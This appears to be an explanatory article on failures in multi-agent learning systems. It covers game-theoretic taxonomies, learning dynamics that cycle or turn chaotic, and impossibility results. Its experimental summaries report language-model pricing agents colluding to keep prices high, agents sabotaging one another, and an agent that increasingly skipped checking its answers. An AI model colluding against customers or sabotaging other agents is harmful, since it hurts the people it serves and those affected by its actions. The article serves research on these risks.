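# Emergent Miscoordination and Escalation in Multi-Agent Learning Systems

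## What it means for learning agents to coordinate badly

A multi-agent learning system is a group of programs that act in the same environment and adjust their behavior based on experience. Examples include the pricing algorithms of rival sellers on an online marketplace and several AI coding assistants working in one repository. Each program, called an agent, observes part of its environment, chooses actions, and does better or worse by some measure, such as profit, a numerical reward, or success at a task a user has described in words.

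Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed set of examples, so the right answer doesn't change while the program learns. Vidal explains in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that this assumption fails for a group because each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. Each agent's best action therefore keeps changing. Such a group can do badly even when no agent is faulty. Its agents may settle into a poor routine, crowd onto the same resource, answer each hostile move with a harsher one, or never stop adjusting. The terms for these problems come largely from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

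### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's payoff depends on the actions of all the agents. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. A small table can fully describe a game with two agents and a few actions. In the table below, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to the left or to the right. The first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff and the second is Driver 2's.

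| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. It may always pick the same action, or it may be a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If sᵢ is agent i's strategy, s₋ᵢ the other agents' strategies and uᵢ agent i's payoff, the condition is uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ.

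"Both left" and "both right" pass this test, since a driver who switches sides alone drops from 1 to 0. Each is a convention, a joint pattern of behaviour that works only if everyone follows it, and nothing in the table favours either. But even agents who want exactly the same thing can be in a bad equilibrium. In this game, that happens when each driver tosses a fair coin. Either side then earns the other driver ½ on average, so neither gains by changing, and the two meet head-on half the time.

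The second game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent either cooperates or defects.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, and the same holds for Agent 2, so in the only Nash equilibrium both defect and earn 1 each, although both would earn 3 if they cooperated. A social dilemma is a game with this structure for two or more agents, such as people fishing a shared lake. Each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

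Equilibrium is a limited guide to how learning programs behave. As Vidal notes, the concept describes well-informed reasoners who know the payoffs, and a game may have several equilibria with no indication of which one will occur. Repeating the game adds more equilibria, because agents can base their moves on earlier ones and punish a defector. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games identifies the outcomes agents could sustain but does not predict which one a given adaptive process will reach. That depends on the learning dynamics, or how the agents' strategies change over time as they adapt to one another.

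### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used classification of these failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, February 2025). It sorts failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a poor joint outcome among agents whose goals are compatible. Under the strict definition, the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, like members of a team that wins or loses together. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not qualify. Hammond and colleagues also include cases that come close, such as two self-driving cars for which the harm from a collision would far exceed what either could gain by overtaking.

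Researchers tested a version of the driving game with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). A second model described road scenes to both, and each chose a manoeuvre. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the special training. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules, this failure rate does not estimate how often real vehicles would collide. It shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule. Communication would usually prevent this. When agents have the same preferences, none has a reason to lie, so one can announce its move and the rest can follow. The problem remains where decisions take a split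 second, where messages take substantial resources to send, or where the agents do not realise that they need to coordinate.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when agents have mixed motives, meaning that their goals differ. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Mutual defection in the second table is off the frontier because another outcome would give both agents 3 instead of 1. The definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. It excludes successful exploitation, which many people would expect it to include. The cell in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0 lies on the frontier, so it doesn't count as conflict.

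Collusion is cooperation that others have good reason to oppose. Suppose the agents in the second table are two shops and "cooperate" means "keep the price high". The 3, 3 cell is then the shops' best joint result, but their customers, who do not appear in the table, pay higher prices. Whether that result is a success or a failure depends on whose interests we count.

All three failures appeared in experiments that the AI company Anthropic ran on groups of its own Claude models and reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) matches the results to the taxonomy: groups failed to pool what their members knew, pricing agents colluded, and agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another.

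The distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion matters because their remedies differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a failure by agents to achieve their own objectives, which shared protocols or better error handling can help prevent. Conflict and collusion arise when agents pursue their objectives competently. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems improve, while the other two may grow. *Institutional AI* also holds that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift toward conflict or collusion whatever their safety training. The prisoner's dilemma supports this claim only for agents who meet once and care only about their payoffs in the game. If agents expect to meet again, the prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation.

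### Where escalation fits, and what drives the failures

Escalation is a sequence in which each side's response makes the other's next response more severe. The taxonomy has no separate heading for it. Hammond and colleagues file their main example, a simulation in which language models directed eight nations, under conflict, and name destabilising dynamics as the factor behind it. Using both categories makes sense because conflict is an outcome and escalation is one way to reach it. A truce can stop escalation before it does much harm. Escalation also occurs outside warfare: when one user of a shared resource starts to take too much, others often take more in response, and the resource runs down faster.

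Learning that never settles is also a property of the path agents take as they learn, and it can occur whatever their goals. In one of Vidal's examples, two learners would both benefit from choosing different actions, but they keep switching at the same time, so their actions always match. Constant change is sometimes harmless, but it does damage when the designers of a market or network have relied on the agents settling.

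Destabilising dynamics is one of seven risk factors in the taxonomy. The factors are largely independent of the agents' goals, so the same factor can produce different failures. Private information, for instance, can lead teammates to miscoordinate and rivals to enter a fight that both would have avoided had they known more.

| Risk factor | How it does harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information, which leads to misunderstanding, deception or failed bargains |
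| Network effects | A small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition or users' choices favour agents with undesirable habits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable swings, as in the 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises and so miss joint gains, or they can, and use the ability to make threats |
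| Emergent agency | Harmless components combine into a collective with new capabilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new ways to attack and new points to attack |

When the taxonomy appeared, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. That statement is now out of date. Eighteen months later, the foundation's research strategist, Will Anderson, drew lessons from real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson treats the tension between avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion as a practical problem for companies that train agents to work in groups.

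### What "emergent" claims

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "emergent" in a strong sense, for system behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components because it arises through their interaction. Taken literally, this might exclude the ambulance experiment, since anyone who knew both driving rules could have foreseen the clash. For questions of safety, it is enough to use a weaker sense, in which a failure is emergent if testing any one agent alone cannot reveal it. The ambulance experiment meets this definition because each driving model followed its own country's rule and would have shown no error when tested separately.

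One of the Anthropic experiments tests how working in a group affects agents' decisions. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, by talking and then voting. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that individual agents alone knew should have been enough to identify the right one. A lone agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups chose correctly in 17 to 36% of episodes for most models and in about 85% for Mythos 5, with 400 episodes per model. Since a lone agent does well with the same facts, the groups' poorer results must come from the exchange between agents.

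Changes to the design of individual agents can still address the cause. The Mythos 5 result suggests that using a different model can repair much of the damage, and a tester who already suspected the weakness could place one agent among scripted colleagues and watch whether it speaks up. But it is hard to know in advance what to look for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends running the agents together as they will be deployed, over many rounds, because such failures often need time to develop and spread. Anderson's more general reason is that a group may not share the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has.

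### Three things called "learning"

Researchers describe three different kinds of system as learning. In the first, agents update their parameters, the stored numbers that determine their behaviour, while they interact. A simple pricing algorithm, for example, may keep a running score for each price and shift toward the prices that have earned most. In the second, a language model's parameters stay frozen, but its input includes a record of earlier rounds, which changes how it acts. This is called in-context adaptation, and it lasts only as long as the record remains in the input. In the third, a stateless model answers each query with no record of the previous ones.

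Strictly speaking, a stateless model does not learn. A group of them can still change its behaviour over time, because each answer alters something in the shared environment, such as a price or a file, and the next query starts from there. Hammond and colleagues describe the difference between non-adaptive and adaptive agents in terms of dynamical systems. When agents do not adapt, only their actions and the environment change, whereas adaptive agents' strategies are also variables that change according to a learning rule. The two driving models did not adapt, so their thousandth meeting would have gone much like their first. Adaptive agents might have fixed the problem after one near miss, or they might have changed sides at the same moment and blocked the road again.

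Evidence about one kind of system is weak evidence about another, even when both start from the same model. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave one language model 109 tasks from four environments, including software repair and database queries, and let it learn from its own attempts in different ways. Without any adaptation, it succeeded on 28.8% of attempts. The best method of keeping past attempts in context raised this to 49.4%, updating parameters by reinforcement learning raised it to 37.0%, and the best combination reached 51.6%. A second way of updating parameters left the model slightly worse than no adaptation. The model's habits also diverged. On the database tasks, the model that learned in context increasingly submitted answers without first running a query, while the model that learned by reinforcement continued to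 check much more often. These agents worked alone, so the results are not direct evidence about groups, but in a group, whether one agent checks its answers would affect the others that rely on them.

Bichler and colleagues extend the comparison to a pricing game in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer, so the one-round Nash equilibrium is close to cost. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways, including each with itself. After ten million rounds, prices had fallen to the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings. Pairs of off-the-shelf language models kept prices high in the same game when each model posted a price every round after reading the full market history, including its rival's prices. When the models instead read summaries of their own results and issued a spread of prices every 25 rounds, prices fell to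 near the lowest available. Further tests in a related market, where the goods differed, attributed most of this difference to the information the models received. Hiding the rival's price and condensing the history each lowered prices considerably, while the form in which the models gave their prices made little difference. Each setting had five runs and results varied widely between them, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

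A regulator who had studied only the standard algorithms would have expected low prices everywhere, but this would have been correct for only one of the two ways of deploying the language models. The standard algorithms and the language models also differed in speed. When no learner could work out what every possible price would have earned, markets took a median of about 600,000 rounds to become competitive. In one illustrative run, a language-model agent was matching a simple pricing rule by round 3, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

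*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a more hopeful result for agents that learn in context. It proves that language-model agents will eventually play a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if they form increasingly accurate beliefs about the other agents from the history of play and learn to respond well to those beliefs. The theorem does not rule out high prices, because a repeated pricing game has equilibria near the monopoly price as well as near cost. The proof also concerns the long run, and a deployed agent may play only a few hundred rounds.

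## Why learning rules can circle without reaching equilibrium

Agents that forecast one another well enough can reach a Nash equilibrium in the long run. Most learning programs use a simpler method, shifting toward whatever has worked well so far. Two such programs can circle an equilibrium forever or move steadily away from it, even when each follows a rule that performs well by the usual standard. How this happens depends on the learning rule, the game and the step size.

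### Three learning rules

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, an agent counts its opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response to them. An agent that is rewarded for matching its opponent's coin, and has seen 60 heads in 100 rounds, plays heads. When the counts of heads and tails are almost equal, a single observation can change its choice.

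Multiplicative weights is a more gradual rule. The agent holds a probability xᵢ for each action i. After each round it multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff uᵢ, then rescales so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

xᵢ(new) = xᵢ exp(ηuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(ηuⱼ)

The step size η sets how strongly one round's payoffs move the agent.

The replicator equation comes from biology, where it describes how the shares of competing types change in a population. It also describes multiplicative weights when the steps become very small. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, give the derivation. For small η, exp(ηuᵢ) is close to 1 + ηuᵢ. The sum in the denominator is then close to 1 + ηū, where ū is the agent's average payoff across its actions. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 1 + η(uᵢ − ū), so one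 update changes xᵢ by ηxᵢ(uᵢ − ū), plus terms of order η². Divide by η, let η shrink to zero, and the extra terms vanish:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

An action gains probability when it earns more than the agent's average and loses it when it earns less.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. In its only Nash equilibrium both players show heads half the time.

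Let x be the probability that Player 1 shows heads and y the probability that Player 2 does. Heads earns Player 1 an average of 2y − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2y. Player 2's payoffs have the opposite sign. The replicator equations are then

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

If Player 1 favours heads, Player 2 drifts toward tails. Once Player 2 favours tails, Player 1 drifts toward tails as well, which makes heads attractive to Player 2, and so on around. To see whether the loop closes, take the quantity

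V = ln x(1 − x) + ln y(1 − y)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = [(1 − 2x)/x(1 − x)] dx/dt + [(1 − 2y)/y(1 − y)] dy/dt

Substituting the two equations gives 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) − 2(1 − 2y)(2x − 1). The two products are equal, so the difference is zero and V never changes. V has its maximum, about −2.77, at the equilibrium and falls toward the edges of the strategy space. Players who start away from the equilibrium therefore stay on one closed loop around it and never reach it.

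The result extends to every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their actions. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) shows that in such games the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far each player's strategy is from its equilibrium strategy, stays constant. In matching pennies this sum is −V/2 − 2 ln 2, so it is constant whenever V is. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a broader version for "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules that includes the replicator equation. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different rules from the family, and also for networks of players in pairwise zero-sum games.

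Real programs take steps of finite size, and then the loop does not close. With η = 0.5, each round of multiplicative weights multiplies Player 1's odds of heads, x/(1 − x), by exp(2y − 1) and divides Player 2's odds by exp(2x − 1). Start at x = 0.70 and y = 0.50. In the first round Player 1 has no reason to move, while Player 2's odds fall from 1 to exp(−0.4) = 0.67, which makes y = 0.40. Continuing in this way gives:

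| Round | x | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −2.95 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.22 | −3.15 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.62 | −3.52 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.92 | −4.05 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.46 | −4.66 |

After about one lap, Player 1 shows heads 96% of the time instead of 70%, because each update moves the players outside their current loop. If we plot the logarithms of the players' odds, the loops of constant V are convex curves, and each update is a straight step along the tangent, which lands outside the curve.

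Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and toward the boundary, where players almost stop using some of their actions. Their result covers players with different step sizes, including decreasing ones. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that players who learn from randomly sampled actions also tend toward strategies near the boundary.

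### Regret, and why averages mislead

These findings seem to clash with the reputation of multiplicative weights, which textbooks often describe as converging to equilibrium in zero-sum games. That description concerns the average of play over time, and it rests on the concept of regret. An agent's regret is the gap between what the best single strategy would have earned per round, chosen in hindsight, and what the agent did earn:

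Regret(t) = max over p of (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ [u(p, s₋ᵢ(τ)) − u(sᵢ(τ), s₋ᵢ(τ))] dτ

Here p is a fixed strategy and s₋ᵢ(τ) is what the other agents did at time τ. A no-regret rule drives this gap to zero or below. Mertikopoulos and colleagues bound the gap by Ω/t for their family of rules in continuous time, whatever the other agents do. The constant Ω depends on the rule, and for the replicator equation with two actions it is ln 2, or about 0.69. After 100 units of time, a player of matching pennies using this equation has a regret of at most 0.007, although the player is still going around the same loop. In discrete time the guarantee is weaker and requires the step size to shrink.

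In a zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most ε, and Player 1 has earned an average of v per round. No fixed strategy could have earned Player 1 more than v + ε per round against Player 2's average strategy, or Player 1's regret would exceed ε. By the same reasoning, no fixed strategy of Player 2 could have held Player 1's average strategy to less than v − ε. So if both players adopted their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching.

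In matching pennies, the replicator equation for Player 1 means that the logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 2(2y − 1). Over a full lap that logarithm returns to its starting value, so the average of 2y − 1 is zero and the average of y is exactly ½, even though the players' deviations from equilibrium don't shrink from one lap to the next.

Researchers call the stronger property, in which the current strategies themselves approach equilibrium, last-iterate or last-round convergence. If training ends before deployment, a designer can store and deploy the average strategy. Agents that keep learning after deployment act on their current strategies, so anyone who interacts with them at a given moment can face strategies far from equilibrium even when the average is close to it. In round 16 of the table, for example, an opponent who knew Player 1's current strategy could win an average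 of 0.92 per round by showing tails.

Outside zero-sum games, average play is only guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. That set can be very large. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite a result of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players have negative regret at all times yet play only strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

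### Shapley's game and sink equilibria

In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play does not converge to equilibrium, even on average. He defined the game by the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. The following table shows one such game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
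| **Row 3** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number, and the column player wants to be one ahead. In the only Nash equilibrium, each plays all three actions equally often and earns 1 on average. If play starts at Row 1, Column 1, the column player soon prefers Column 2, then the row player prefers Row 2, then the column player prefers Column 3, and so on through six cells and back to the start. This cycle skips the three cells that pay 0, 0.

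Each stage lasts longer than the one before, because a longer history takes more new evidence to overturn. For the payoffs above, the switching conditions imply that each stage is about 2.55 times as long as the previous one in the long run. The latest stage therefore makes up about 60% of the whole record by the time it ends, so the average keeps swinging and never settles.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain which of these cycles persist. They draw a graph with a dot for each cell, or combination of actions. An arrow leads from one dot to another if a single agent can make that change alone without lowering its payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of dots that no arrow leaves and in which every dot can be reached from every other by following arrows. A single dot is a sink equilibrium if each agent would lower its payoff by changing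 its action alone. In Shapley's game, the only sink equilibrium is the ring of six cells.

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle attracts nearby paths under the replicator equation. The proof uses only the direction of the arrows, so the result still holds if the estimated payoffs are wrong, as long as their order is right.

They also give a test for whether other cycles are stable. Under the continuous version of fictitious play, the agents' accumulated payoffs grow along straight lines between switches, so a matrix can represent each stage and the product of these matrices represents one lap. For a stable cycle, this product has an eigenvalue that is real, greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others. This eigenvalue is the factor by which one lap stretches the accumulated payoffs. The payoffs in the corresponding eigenvector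 must also generate the cycle's own sequence of best responses. In the game above, the factor is 2.55 to the sixth power, so each lap takes about 270 times as long as the last. For four-step cycles like that of matching pennies, the factor is exactly 1, so they neither attract nor repel nearby paths and are not limit cycles.

A cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation, which suggests that stable cycles depend more on the game than on the learning rule. A computer can quickly check whether a given cycle is stable, but Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open whether it can also find a stable cycle quickly. Their test does not cover motion that never repeats.

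### What the impossibility results assume

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no learning rule in a large class can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that an agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Two trading programs with different owners would normally be uncoupled, since neither has access to the other's objectives. The theorem applies even if agents don't try to improve their payoffs, but it assumes that the rule is smooth and deterministic, runs in continuous time and responds only to current strategies. It also assumes that small disturbances around the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate.

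One of their two proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players are arranged in a ring, and each chooses between two actions. A player earns 1 for choosing a different action from the next player and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability one half.

1. Change Player 3's payoffs slightly. The unique equilibrium moves to a point where Player 1 uses a probability slightly different from ½ and the others still use ½.
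2. A rule that always converges must be at rest at this new equilibrium, so Player 1 does not move there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled Player 1 must therefore also stay still at that point in the original game.
4. It follows that, at the original equilibrium, a small change in Player 1's strategy produces no force on that same strategy. The same argument applies to Players 2 and 3.
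5. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium then has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is a contradiction.

Every uncoupled rule of this type therefore fails for some game, even if we consider only games arbitrarily close to Jordan's. Some uncoupled rules do converge in zero-sum games, where an agent's own payoffs reveal the other's. Memory and randomness also help. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that agents who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can almost surely reach an equilibrium without randomised strategies, if the game has one. Language-model agents usually sample their outputs at random and read a history, so the 2003 theorem does not apply to them directly.

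Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. They gave a two-player game, with three actions each, in which no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges to the set of equilibria from all starting points, even if the rule can use all players' payoffs. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. If every path ended on that loop, the loop would have to share certain topological features with the whole space of strategies. But the loop has a hole that the space lacks, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

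This result is narrower than its summary suggests. The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs coincide exactly in ways that almost any small change would remove. The theorem also uses a strict definition of convergence, under which the equilibria must be the only points that play can return to, even with arbitrarily small nudges. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it.

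They also prove a version for approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. It holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and it still applies if the payoffs of the games it covers change slightly. But under this version, a learning rule succeeds only if play returns to every approximate equilibrium and to nothing else. A rule that took all players to one exact equilibrium would not meet this standard, although few people would call that a failure of learning.

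A practical flaw of the straight-line rule is that agents must compute the equilibrium before they take a step. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this computation is the real obstacle. They conjecture that if some rule reached equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps were easy to compute, then computers could find Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. They showed that two specific families of convergent rules are intractable under standard assumptions, but left the general conjecture open. The conjecture is hard to settle because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still need an exponential number of them.

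### Where learning does settle

These results do not show that learning usually fails. In a potential game, when one agent alone switches its action, a single function of everyone's actions rises or falls by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The simplest case is a team with one shared reward, where the reward is that function. Under the replicator equation, the function never decreases, so play cannot cycle. Large learning steps can break this guarantee and even produce chaos.

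Strict equilibria, in which each agent would lose by switching alone, attract learners that start nearby. Near such an equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium action earns more than its alternatives, so the replicator equation raises its probability further. Equilibria that require randomising lack this property. As Milionis and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work, "follow the regularized leader" learning rules cannot settle stably on them in effectively any game. In the driving game, learners will abandon the coin toss and settle on the left or the right. Strict equilibria can still be bad outcomes, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

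A small change to multiplicative weights stops the spiral in zero-sum games. The optimistic version replaces the latest payoff in the update with a forecast, calculated as twice the latest payoff minus the one before. This adjusts for the opponent's expected next move and pulls each step inward. With the same start and step size as in the table, the optimistic players are at x = 0.50 and y = 0.51 after 16 rounds, compared with 0.96 and 0.46 under the ordinary rule. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that the current strategies converge in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium.

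That convergence can be extremely slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traced the delay to equilibria that use some action only rarely. Players then spend many rounds near the boundary, where each update brings them almost no closer to equilibrium. If δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially in 1/δ, and a matching lower bound shows that no better analysis can remove this exponential growth. Cai and colleagues had earlier shown that, for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the final strategies remain a fixed distance from equilibrium. A designer who doesn't know the equilibrium in advance therefore can't predict when the agents will be close to it.

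### Whether a cycle is worse than an equilibrium

Failing to reach equilibrium does harm only if the equilibrium would have been better. In the version of Shapley's game above, the two players together earn 2 per round at the equilibrium and 3 in every cell of the cycle. In Jordan's game, the three players together earn 1.5 at the equilibrium and 2 in each of the cycle's six combinations, which are those where the players do not all choose alike. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues on variants of Jordan's game in which the cycle's advantage is arbitrarily large.

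Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied connected games with any number of players in which each player has two actions and at most one other player affects its payoff. They showed that learning in these games can converge or cycle but cannot become chaotic. Under further conditions on the payoffs that still hold under small errors, the average total payoff is at least as high as in the worst Nash equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to all learning that fails to converge, since they also cite research in which chaotic learning leads to highly inefficient outcomes.

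One player can also do poorly even when the combined payoff is high. In Shapley's game the players take turns earning 2 and 1, and under fictitious play each turn lasts about 2.55 times as long as the previous one. After a dozen turns, a player earning 1 waits tens of thousands of times as long for its turn to earn 2 as it did at the start.

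## Coupled learning equations, chaos and sudden shifts

The replicator equation describes learners with perfect memory, which weigh old payoffs as heavily as new ones, but many programs discount old experience. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) added forgetting to the equation and showed that two very simple learners can behave chaotically. Such learners follow fixed rules with no randomness, yet tiny differences in their starting strategies grow until nobody can predict their behaviour far ahead.

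### From private rewards to coupled equations

Two agents, X and Y, repeatedly choose among N actions. Neither knows the payoff table or that it is playing a game, and each sees only its own rewards. The derivation for X has six steps.

1. **Scoring.** X keeps a score Qᵢ for each action i. At each step it adds the action's reward Rᵢ and drops a fraction α of the old score, so Qᵢ(new) = Qᵢ + Rᵢ − αQᵢ. With α = 0, X forgets nothing.
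2. **Choosing.** X picks action i with probability xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ). The sensitivity β sets how strongly X favours actions with higher scores.
3. **Averaging.** Suppose the agents interact many times between changes of strategy. Luck then averages out, Rᵢ becomes the mean reward of action i against Y's current strategy, and dQᵢ/dt = Rᵢ − αQᵢ.
4. **Differentiating.** Taking the logarithm of the choice rule and differentiating gives (1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = β(dQᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dQⱼ/dt).
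5. **Substituting.** Inserting the averaged scores turns the right-hand side into β(Rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼRⱼ) − αβ(Qᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼQⱼ).
6. **Removing the scores.** The choice rule implies that β(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) = ln(xᵢ/xⱼ), so the scores drop out:

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = β(Rᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼRⱼ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

Y obeys an equation of the same form. If X earns aᵢⱼ when it plays i and Y plays j, then Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ. Each agent's equation therefore contains the other's strategy, so the equations are coupled.

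The first term on the right, the payoff term, is the replicator equation multiplied by β. The second, the memory-loss term, depends only on the agent's own strategy. As the agent forgets the payoffs that led it to prefer some actions, this term pulls its strategy back toward choosing all actions equally often. For an agent that plays one of two actions 90% of the time, the sum in this term is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or −0.22, for the common action and +1.98 for the rare one.

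A little forgetting can stabilize the dynamics. In matching pennies it turns the closed loops into inward spirals, and near the equilibrium the players' distance from it shrinks at rate α. Ahmed, Hegazi and Elgazzar, in *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games*, report the same effect in a courtship game that cycles under perfect memory. With heavy forgetting, agents choose nearly at random, almost regardless of the payoffs. This is the only reason cooperation rises toward 50% as α grows in the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma.

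### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato and Crutchfield then applied the equations to rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, while a tie is worth ε_X to X and ε_Y to Y. At the equilibrium, both agents play each action a third of the time.

If ties give both agents a payoff of zero and memory is perfect, the agents' strategies circle the equilibrium regularly. If a tie instead gives X a payoff of 0.5 and Y a payoff of -0.5, the game is still zero-sum, but whether the motion is regular or chaotic depends on the agents' starting strategies. In two simulations, Y started with 10% rock, 20% scissors and 70% paper. The motion was regular when X started with 30% rock, 5% scissors and 65% paper, but chaotic when X started with 5% rock, 35% scissors and 60% paper.

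Forgetting lets the agents settle into a pattern. With perfect memory, a cloud of nearby starting points keeps the same volume as it moves (in suitable coordinates), so no pattern can draw in all the paths around it. Memory loss shrinks this volume at the rate (N − 1)(α_X + α_Y). Paths can then settle to a fixed point, a limit cycle, or a chaotic attractor, which is a set of states that draws in nearby paths but where they never repeat. With α = 0.01 for both agents and ε_X = 0.5, the agents reached a limit cycle at ε_Y = 0.025 and a chaotic attractor at ε_Y = −0.365.

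Sato and Crutchfield varied ε_Y from −1 to 1 and found chaos over a significant part of that range. They identified it using the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate, which is positive when motion is chaotic. When the game was nearly zero-sum, the agents could also reach the equilibrium.

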